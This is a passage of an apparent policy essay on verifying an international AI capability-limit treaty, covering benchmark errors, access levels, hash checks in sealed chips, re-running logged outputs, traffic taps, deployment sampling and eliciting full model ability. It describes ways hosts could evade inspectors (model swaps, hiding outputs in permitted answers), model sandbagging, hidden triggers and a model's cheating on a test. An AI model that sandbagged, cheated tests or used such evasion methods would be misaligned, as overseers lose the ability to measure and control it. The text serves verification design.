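Keeping the tasks private does not prevent errors in them. FrontierMath consists mostly of unpublished problems written by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements.

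A correction like this could put an unchanged model in breach of a fixed limit. A limit set as a margin over a reference model would be less affected, because inspectors could rescore both models on the corrected tasks and much of the rise in scores would cancel out.

Inspectors can re-score a test only if they keep the models' answers. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two of the hardest problems. The set had 50 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. Epoch fixed an error in the automatic grading of one problem by grading the stored answers again. The other problem was stated incorrectly, so Epoch had to run the leading models again. Inspectors who found an error in a problem statement would also need access to the model they had tested, and by then the host might have replaced it.

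### How the limit drifts

Even with sound tasks and a clear scoring rule, a limit will not keep the same meaning for long, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimates this efficiency improves by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 across several studies.

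If training a model takes *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, training a model of the same ability will take *C* / *gᵗ* operations after *t* years. A model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years at *g* = 3, which 128 H100 chips could perform in just over a month at top speed. At *g* = 60 it would need less than 5 × 10¹⁹, which a single chip could perform in about 13 hours. Extrapolating the higher rate that far would be rash, but drafters who plan for the lower rate and turn out to be wrong would have very little time to react.

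The estimates come from a period when developers were also using much more computation every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If so, small developers gain less from new methods than the averages suggest, and a treaty that capped the size of training runs might also slow progress.

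Barnett concludes that states would have to keep lowering a ceiling on training computation to make up for better methods. They would not have to lower a fixed capability limit, since the forbidden ability stays the same, but more and more sites would be able to reach it. A limit that only a few companies could exceed at first might be within reach of hundreds of ordinary data centres a few years later, and inspectors would have to visit them all or accept larger gaps in their coverage.

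Open models shorten the time further. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. For cyber abilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Public benchmarks may understate the gap. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that it is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, which would turn Epoch's four months into seven or eight.

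If these lags persist, within a year anyone could download a model that exceeds a limit set at today's frontier, probably before most parliaments had ratified the treaty. The parties could also restrict the publication of weights, or set the limit high enough to leave time to negotiate another agreement. Otherwise, inspectors will soon flag sites where someone has only downloaded a freely available model.

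Negotiators might keep the limit from becoming outdated by tying it to the best existing model, for example by barring most sites from running any model within 8 points of it on Epoch's index. The limit would then rise whenever a better model was released. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, so the limit would have risen from 142 to 158 in 13 months. GPT-5.5, which was one of the best models in the world when OpenAI released it in April 2026, scored 158. This arrangement preserves the leader's advantage, so it would suit a state that mainly fears being overtaken, but it offers little to one worried about what the models can do, because it permits any ability once the best model is far enough ahead.

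A fixed limit with regular reviews is the obvious compromise, but its effect depends heavily on what happens when the states can't agree at a review. If the old limit stays in force, the state that prefers a strict limit can block every change. If it lapses, the other state can remove the limit by refusing to agree on a new one.

### Who writes and guards the tasks

Public tasks end up in training data, so inspectors need secret tasks that someone must write and keep. After its first audit, OpenAI argued that privately written tests were increasingly necessary despite their cost. Access to secret tasks can also be unequal. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of its problems. OpenAI's models are also tested on that benchmark. Competitors could object to this arrangement even if nobody cheated, and hostile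 governments would object much more strongly.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) contrasts two models of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear programmes, whereas the parties to arms control treaties check each other's conduct against a negotiated protocol. Either model could be applied to the custody of AI test tasks. An AI agency could employ its own task writers and keep a secret bank of tasks. Without an agency, each state could write the tasks for inspecting the other, so that the inspected state would not see them in advance.

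The inspecting state would then have a reason to write easy tasks, which raise the host's scores. A reference model removes much of this incentive because its score would rise too. The inspecting state could still look for tasks that the reference model fails and newer models pass. The agreement could discourage this by giving the host the right to examine a random sample of tasks after each inspection, although nobody could reuse those tasks.

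Inspectors would use up tasks quickly anyway, since a host that can record the session will know the tasks afterwards. Visiting 20 sites four times a year, with 100 new tasks per visit, would take 8,000 tasks a year. The corrected FrontierMath has 338, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve. Inspectors would have to reuse tasks, let a computer generate variants of them, or test where the host cannot record anything. A cyber task built on a real and unknown security flaw would be a good test of the ability, but no intelligence service would want to show it to a rival.

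Automatic marking is the easiest to agree on, but the faults in the software benchmarks came largely from automatic tests. Human markers can recognise a correct solution that the test writers did not expect, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Scientific American describes a mathematics test whose organisers paid experts to gather at Harvard for two days of marking. The experts accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some answers were so close to this rather vague boundary that the final scores remained slightly uncertain. If a result were a few answers away from a treaty limit, governments would presumably use their own mathematicians to dispute which flaws were minor.

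### Acting on an uncertain result

Companies already apply capability thresholds to their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find previously unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, without a human directing the individual steps. This description contains no score, so people at the company have to judge whether the evidence fits it, and in 2026 OpenAI had to do so with incomplete evidence.

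On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical ability, citing internal tests and expert assessments. This doubt was enough for OpenAI to expand its testing, pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement.

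OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. The threshold therefore determined how OpenAI had to handle Astra but did not forbid the model. A treaty could work the same way. Barnett and colleagues define capability thresholds as levels that trigger a specified response, which may be a halt or only better security.

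METR resolved its doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol in the opposite direction. Although it had three irreconcilable figures, it concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. Both judgements may have been right, but two governments looking at equally unclear evidence would each choose the rule that suited them. The treaty therefore has to state in advance what inspectors should do when they cannot tell whether a model is over the limit.

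A rule that copied OpenAI's "cannot rule out" would be easy to abuse. Nobody can currently establish an upper bound on what a model can do, as Scher points out, so a hostile state could keep a rival's best models under suspicion indefinitely. But if inspectors had to wait for certainty, the host could go on using the model in the meantime. OpenAI needed 25 days with complete access to its own model, and foreign inspectors with less access would probably need longer.

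The parties could deal with this in two steps. If a model's uncertainty interval crossed the limit, the host would have to allow further tests and run no additional copies for 30 days. The prohibition would apply only if those tests put the model clearly above the limit. The parties would still have to decide what to do if the results were still unclear after 30 days, and a host with a valuable model would presumably insist on returning to normal use.

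## Getting access to the model that is in use

A capability limit is of little use unless inspectors can test the model that the host actually runs. The host might give them access through a public website, a private connection with the safety filters off, or a copy of the weights in a guarded room, and each would support different conclusions. Because the host could provide a weaker model than the one that serves its users, inspectors also need to check that the model they test is the one users get.

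### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access that AI companies give outside evaluators. With black-box access, evaluators send questions and read the answers. With grey-box access, they also see some internal values, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to fine-tune the model. Treaty inspectors would need a finer scale, because a host that accepts one kind of black-box access may well refuse another.

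| Access | What inspectors can establish | What the host exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the model does for ordinary users, with its filters on | Nothing that a customer could not already see |
| Unfiltered interface | What the model can do when nothing makes it refuse | A version that would also help with an attack |
| Fine-tuning | What further training brings out | Weak points in the model's safeguards |
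| Weights and internals | Whether two copies are identical, and whether there are signs of hidden triggers | The model's design, and the model itself if anyone can copy the file |
| Inside the laboratory | What the host is building, and whether its declarations match | Research methods, plans and conversations among staff |

Inspectors could test a model through its public interface from home, without asking permission. But Charnock and colleagues warn that the safeguards around a released model can hide how capable it is, and that limits on the number of requests can leave evaluators with too few results for a sound conclusion. An inspector who sees a model refuse to write an attack program learns little about whether it could write one. A model that a government runs only for its own agencies has no public interface.

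To provide an unfiltered interface, the host switches off the blocking software and supplies a version of the model that does not refuse, if it has one. The host would worry that an inspector could use this version to prepare a cyberattack. Inspectors would also want to read the model's written reasoning, which can help them tell a refusal or a weak effort from a real inability. Next-word probabilities make scores less noisy, but Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can also use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

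Inspectors with deeper access could fine-tune the model and search its internals for triggers, phrases that make it behave differently. No host would give a rival this access by handing over the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. Under a treaty, inspectors would bring their programs to the model and leave with only the results.

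Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, warned in May that without deeper access, governments might soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo has a professional interest in better access, but the warning is reasonable because black-box tests depend entirely on a model's outputs, and a model could withhold some of its capabilities.

### Models that anyone can download

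Inspectors can test an open model without anyone's consent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in July 2026. A tester with the weights on its own machines can fine-tune a model, examine its internals and take as long as it likes, and the developer never sees the test tasks.

Open models could save inspectors a lot of work at declared sites. If a host declares that a site runs only DeepSeek V4-Pro, inspectors could spend months testing their own copy at home. At the site, they would only have to check that the model's hash matches their copy's and examine the host's harness. If the hashes differed, the results from home would no longer apply. But the best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so this method does not cover the models that would probably matter most in an agreement.

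### Matching hashes in a sealed part of a chip

Swapping models is easy in a data centre that runs several. Software already decides which machine answers each request. The host could easily recognise an inspector's account and have the software send its requests to a weaker model.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. It can compute a hash of the program and data loaded into it and sign the hash with a private key stored in the chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this to check that the model being tested is the one in use. The chips that serve users and the chips used in the test would each sign a hash of the code and weights they are running, and inspectors would compare the hashes. The hash also covers the harness if the harness runs inside the sealed part.

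The check depends on the chip being secure. A host that extracted the private key from one chip could sign any hash, and it would have months of unsupervised access to the hardware in which to try. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of the technique soon but doubted that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Each side would also have to trust the manufacturer. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify how a chip was designed and made, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

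Large models also do not fit in a sealed environment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a system built to get around this limit. A model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. While the model runs normally on unprotected chips, the host records the values passed between groups of layers and hands over their hashes. An auditor later picks a group at random. A sealed environment on an ordinary processor loads only that group, repeats its calculation and checks that the result matches the record within a small tolerance. The auditor learns whether the check succeeded but never sees the weights.

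Jin and colleagues tested AFTune on real hardware with several open models and report that it slows training only slightly. They designed it for customers who suspect a cloud company of cheating them, and they did not consider attacks on the sealed environment itself, which a state would try first. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a chip, but one such system they cite takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 13 billion weights.

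### Re-running logged outputs

Inspectors can also check a model's identity from its answers. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks one using pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Someone with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the process and should nearly always get the same token. Small differences remain because chips round numbers differently depending on how they group their calculations.

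Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measure how much variation this rounding can cause and flag tokens that an honest run would be very unlikely to produce. They wanted to stop a thief who controls a server from hiding the model's weights in ordinary answers. For a model with 30 billion weights, their check reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the maximum, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

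Inspectors can use the same check to tell whether the declared model wrote a logged answer. The check appears to be sensitive enough, because Rinberg and colleagues describe a closely related test that could distinguish a model from a lower-precision copy of itself, almost without error, from 300 tokens of output. A weak model substituted for a frontier model should differ from it far more than a lower-precision copy would. But at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, an honest host will sometimes fail a check, so inspectors should respond to a pattern of mismatches rather than a single one.

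A model can check a finished answer by reading it in one pass, which is typically three to ten times as fast as writing it. A chip that writes 2,000 tokens per second would need about 27 minutes to write 3,200 answers averaging 1,000 tokens each, and less time to check them.

Methods that avoid a full re-run prove less. Some compare internal values from the host's run with those from a repeat run, but a dishonest host could generate the text with one model and then compute matching values with another. Statistical comparisons require access only to the public interface, but they show only that two sets of answers are similar on average.

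Rinberg and colleagues have published working code, but they tested it on models with 3 to 30 billion weights, much smaller than frontier models. The host would also have to save its seeds and allow a second copy of the model on a machine that inspectors trust. The larger difficulty is that if the host keeps the log, it can leave out everything that a forbidden model wrote.

### Recording all traffic

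The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose would make such omissions much harder, because they hash all data entering or leaving the cluster. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the host a copy of whatever goes to the inspectors, so the host can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes.

The device that contains the taps also has to stop the host from hiding messages in the technical details of the traffic. It overwrites unused parts of each data packet with random numbers. Both sides contribute to these numbers, and neither can see the other's contribution before committing to its own. The device also briefly delays packets to release them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a code. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

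Inspectors then choose hashes at random, and the host must show that a declared model generated the data behind each one. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of detecting a host that misreports 0.1% of its records, no matter how much traffic the site handles.

That may still not be good enough at a very large site. In a cluster of 200,000 chips, 0.1% of the work is the output of about 200 chips, more than the 128 described earlier that could run a model with a trillion weights. To have the same chance of catching a host that misreports 0.01% of its work, inspectors would need 32,000 checks.

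A host could also hide a forbidden model's answers inside a permitted model's answers, using the small variation allowed when answers are checked by re-running the model. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each wrote 2,000 tokens per second, the leak would total 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte file in under three days. At roughly 17 bits per hidden token, it could also carry the full output of nearly 1,200 chips. These are worst-case figures for a cluster running at full capacity with the host controlling every answer. The leak would shrink towards zero if the model's calculations were exactly repeatable, and DeepSeek has published software for its V4 model that is meant to achieve this with little loss of speed.

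Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and the main components already exist. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits of a typical data-centre link, but they cite existing equipment that is fast enough. The scheme also assumes that no data leaves the building by radio, through the power line or on something a person carries out. Even if that assumption holds, a forbidden model could work for weeks inside the cluster and send out only a short result, such as a description of a security hole.

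### Keeping the weights and the tasks secret

During a test, the host's weights and the inspectors' tasks must be on the same machines. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment that runs only code approved by both sides. The host would encrypt its weights and the inspectors would encrypt their tasks. Each side would release its key only after receiving proof from the chip that it was running the approved program. The program would give the model the tasks, mark the answers, output a score and erase everything else.

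A test score reveals very little about a model. A score between 0 and 100 carries less than 7 bits of information, and pass-or-fail results on 100 tasks carry at most 100 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains about eight trillion bits. But inspectors will want more than a score, which would not have shown them the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, for example. They could read the full test record inside a guarded room and take away only an agreed summary.

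If the two sides do not trust any chip enough, they could use an isolated set of machines that both guard. The host would bring the weights on its own computers, and the inspectors would supply the tasks over a connection that both sides can watch. The model has to read the tasks to attempt them, so the host's computers would contain them afterwards. Both sides would have to keep the machines sealed until the tasks were no longer in use, or destroy the storage. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions from other industries, such as escorts, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file.

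### Drawing 40 deployments out of 400

Inspectors will rarely be able to test everything. Suppose a host has 400 declared deployments, each of them one model running with one harness at one site. Two are forbidden, and inspectors test 40 at random each month. The probability that both are among the 360 untested deployments is (360/400) × (359/399), or about 81%, so inspectors have about a 19% chance of testing at least one forbidden deployment in a month. Over twelve independent monthly draws, that chance rises to 1 − 0.81¹², or about 92%.

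Inspectors may draw a forbidden deployment and still fail to recognise it. If each test had a 70% chance of recognising a forbidden model, the chance of catching the host would fall to about 14% in a month and 83% in a year. These figures assume that a model missed in March has the same 70% chance of being recognised if it is tested again in June. Repeating the test will not help if the host has found a reliable way to make the model look weak.

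Inspectors could instead work through the list without repeats and reach every deployment within ten months. But the host would then know which deployments would not be visited again and could move its forbidden models there. A fresh draw each month avoids this problem because any deployment could be picked again.

The calculation also assumes that the host cannot react to the draw. Replacing one model with another may take only minutes, so even a day's notice could bring the chance of detection close to zero. Traffic recording would help, because inspectors could select outputs from the previous month. The host would already have handed over the hashes of those outputs, so it could no longer change them.

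### Inspectors inside the laboratory

All of these techniques are designed to give inspectors as little access as possible. In August 2026, Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, proposed much broader access in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. Under their plan for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier AI companies. They could read, but not alter, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and they could question employees and examine the hardware. AI systems would help them search the material.

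Inspectors in this position could watch engineers choose a model, test it and put it into service, which would make a swap much harder. Choussat and Khoja also suggest measuring how much a model improves during post-training, the further training after the initial run, and using the result to decide whether the company may deploy it. The proposal needs no new technology, but it relies largely on monitoring systems that the companies already run, and a host determined to cheat could keep some work out of them.

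Inspectors could learn the company's trade secrets, but Choussat and Khoja argue that a rival state can get most of these anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company messaging systems. States can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks, or plant spyware in hardware before delivery. On this view, a company that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival even without inspection, so inspection would do it little harm.

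The reply is only partly convincing. Spies take considerable risks to get fragments, whereas an inspector with access to every code repository gets a complete, current picture with the host's permission. The state with the better methods also gives away more. Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads in each other's bases, but reading an AI company's work logs might teach a rival how to build better models, while counting warheads does not teach anyone how to build better warheads. Their case is stronger during a halt, when inspectors would be there to notice if a rival used the stolen methods.

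Choussat and Khoja also focus on frontier companies and large data centres, but an intelligence agency could run a stolen model on a few hundred chips without a frontier company's help.

### What embedded evaluators may see

The closest existing arrangement is domestic and voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting company Accenture would provide the first team of these evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

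Anthropic says the evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. They may also report incidents. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should receive or how they should report their findings. A company need not let every employee handle the weights or read every test result, so "employee-like" access could still exclude both. A treaty would have to list the systems and records that inspectors may open.

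The evaluators' independence is also unsettled. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. More than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no significant commercial business with the companies they assess, The Straits Times reports. Inspectors from a rival state would have the opposite bias, since their government might welcome a finding against the host.

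Outside evaluators currently have very little time to test models. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, was due to have five business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR. A voluntary standard for such evaluations says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. At 20 days each, the 480 tests a year in the sampling example would require about 40 full-time teams. Inspectors could manage with far fewer teams if many of the deployments ran the same model, because they would not need to repeat the full test when the hash matched and the harness was unchanged.

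## Drawing out a model's full ability

A model's test score can be far too low if the inspectors do not know how to get the best out of it. This can happen even when they have the right model, the host is honest, and the model is not sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When another project gave the same model a new harness, it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them in several.

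### The elicitation gap

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. The elicitation gap is the best performance the host can get from the model minus the performance the inspectors get. If the host's engineers can get a model to complete 75% of the tasks and the inspectors can get it to complete 55%, the gap is 20 percentage points. If the limit were 60%, the inspectors would clear a model that the host's engineers could take 15 points over it.

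Inspectors know only the score they obtained. Even an honest host may not know what its engineers could achieve, because they may never have tried the model on these tasks and may later find a better method. A score is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that models sometimes have capabilities that researchers do not know about. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how testers ran the model is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". An inspection report would therefore have to give the harness, the budget and the number of attempts alongside the score.

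### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. If a treaty had set a limit of 80% on this test, Astra would have exceeded it only with the Provider Adapter harness.

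With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The two runs also used different settings for reasoning effort, but this explains little of the difference in scores. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less than the other run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so inspectors using the wrong harness could have spent more money and got a worse result.

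OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. With the settings OpenAI uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

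OpenAI looked into this because the low scores made its models look bad. Under a treaty, a host whose model was close to the limit would have no such reason to tell inspectors that their harness was lowering the model's scores.

### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability *p* in one attempt, it will solve it at least once in *k* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. A model that solves a task 5% of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts.

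An average score does not show how much repeated attempts would help. A model that scores 5% might solve five tasks in a hundred every time and never solve the others, in which case 20 attempts at each task would leave its score at 5%. If it instead has a 5% chance on every task, 20 attempts would raise its score to about 64%. Inspectors need the results for each task to tell these cases apart. A few failures also don't show that a model can't do a task. After five failures in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence, and it takes 59 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 5%.

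Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsettled as of August 2026. A model must write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch then made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and across all attempts Astra solved five. Those attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the fixed-budget run.

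Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra solved a third problem during the fixed-budget run, but they did not count it because the solution cost $405, which was over budget. The overrun happened because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used Sol's, which are about half as high. Astra solved two of the other problems in only one of three attempts each. If its true chance of solving such a problem is one in three, all three attempts will fail about 30% of the time. Repetition did not help on another 56 problems, which had two to five completed attempts each. All 172 of those attempts failed.

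Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Other models or people may have found these solutions, so they are not evidence of what Astra can do. But they show that some problems were closer to being solved than the long run of failures suggested.

Inspectors should count one success in 20 attempts only if the host could recognise it. A checked proof or a working attack program is easy to recognise, but one good piece of medical advice among 20 answers is hard to pick out. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly and gave credit if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer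 was right and 9.3 points when they did not. Some real tasks also allow only one attempt; for example, a failed attack on a live network may alert the defenders.

### The computing budget

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also measured the effect of letting models use more tokens per attempt. The table's last column shows the average gains on a common scale.

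| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | about 1 |
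| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | about 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the computing budget hardly rose. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. Models can do this for many abilities that governments fear, such as cyberattack.

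AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest cyber task, in human working time, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is partly an extrapolation, because AISI puts the longest task in the set at 12 hours, but the larger budget clearly raised the estimate. A model needs millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one, so a small token budget rules out the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

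### Tools, prompts and fine-tuning

Tools let a model do things it could not do by reasoning alone. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra built its own software for each game. In a maze game, it wrote a route finder, then added combat rules and a program that predicted the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. A treaty should do the same, because the host would use both.

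Giving a model more resources does not always improve its results. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models extra memory, helper agents and 476,000 mathematics papers, although neither the more elaborate agent nor the papers had improved accuracy in an earlier test on other open conjectures. They kept these features in case future models could make better use of them.

The result of a test can depend on the choice of question as well as the wording of the prompt. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's observation that Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable have since proved one of Astra's ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. This is an anecdote, and knowing that a proof exists may have helped the people who asked. Still, it suggests that models can have abilities that go unnoticed because nobody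 has asked the right question.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied when fine-tuning brings out an ability that prompting does not, and noted that fine-tuning can also fail. Barnett and Thiergart think it might work for abilities that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known security holes, but nobody can supply training examples of an attack that humans have not invented. Fine-tuning might also teach the model something new, in which case inspectors would be measuring what the model could do with further training. They may want to know this, since a host with the weights could do the same training.

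### When to stop raising the budget

The agreement could fix a minimum, such as five attempts at each task with 50 million tokens per attempt. Inspectors would then check whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. McFadyen and colleagues do this by comparing the score *S* at the full budget *B* with the score at half of it:

*g* = (*S*(*B*) − *S*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate *g* is the rise in score, in percentage points, per tenfold increase in the token budget. Growth counts as weak if *g* is below 1. Inspectors can calculate *g* from a single set of attempts, as long as they record when each success came. If a model scores 58% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million, *g* is about 6.6, and the inspectors would double the budget and continue. If the scores were 60% and 60.2%, *g* would be about 0.7, and they would stop.

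A threshold of 1 is probably too strict for a treaty. In a test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one success in the second half of the budget gives a *g* of 0.7 and two successes give 1.3, so a single lucky attempt could determine whether the inspection continues. A score can also level off for reasons other than the model's ability, such as a time limit or a harness that handles long histories badly, so inspectors should try a second harness before they stop. AISI is working on a similar rule, called "minimum informative budgets", based on whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget grows.

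AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* discusses another way to choose a budget, which the security company Irregular proposed. Evaluators divide the cost of all attempts by the number of successes and choose the budget that gives the lowest cost per success. This is a sensible measure of what an attack would cost a criminal group, but a state that needs only one success could afford to spend well beyond that budget.

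Sometimes the score will not level off at any budget inspectors can afford. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. Suppose the limit is 60%, a model scores 50% with 50 million tokens, and each doubling adds two points. The model would reach the limit after five doublings, at 1.6 billion tokens per attempt. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average with a cap of 50 million tokens, so an attempt at the larger budget might cost about $320, which is trivial for a state. Inspectors should then report that the score was still rising, not that the model was below the limit.

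### The host's harness and its users' results

Inspectors also have to test the model in the harness the host uses. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses. The Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Inspectors could run both kinds and use the higher score to judge whether the model exceeds a fixed limit. ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. Inspectors would want to read it, so the host would have to make it available in the guarded room.

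As a final check, inspectors could compare their results with what users have obtained from the model. If logs show that a user got it to do something harder than anything it managed in the test, the inspectors have underestimated it. Thousands of users will try questions and methods that a small team would never think of. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison systematically. It would expose private conversations, but an agreed program could limit this by searching the logs on the host's premises and reporting only the hardest tasks the model completed. Even so, a host would be very reluctant to allow this for a model that its intelligence services use, although their logs might be the most informative.

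### Cost and staff

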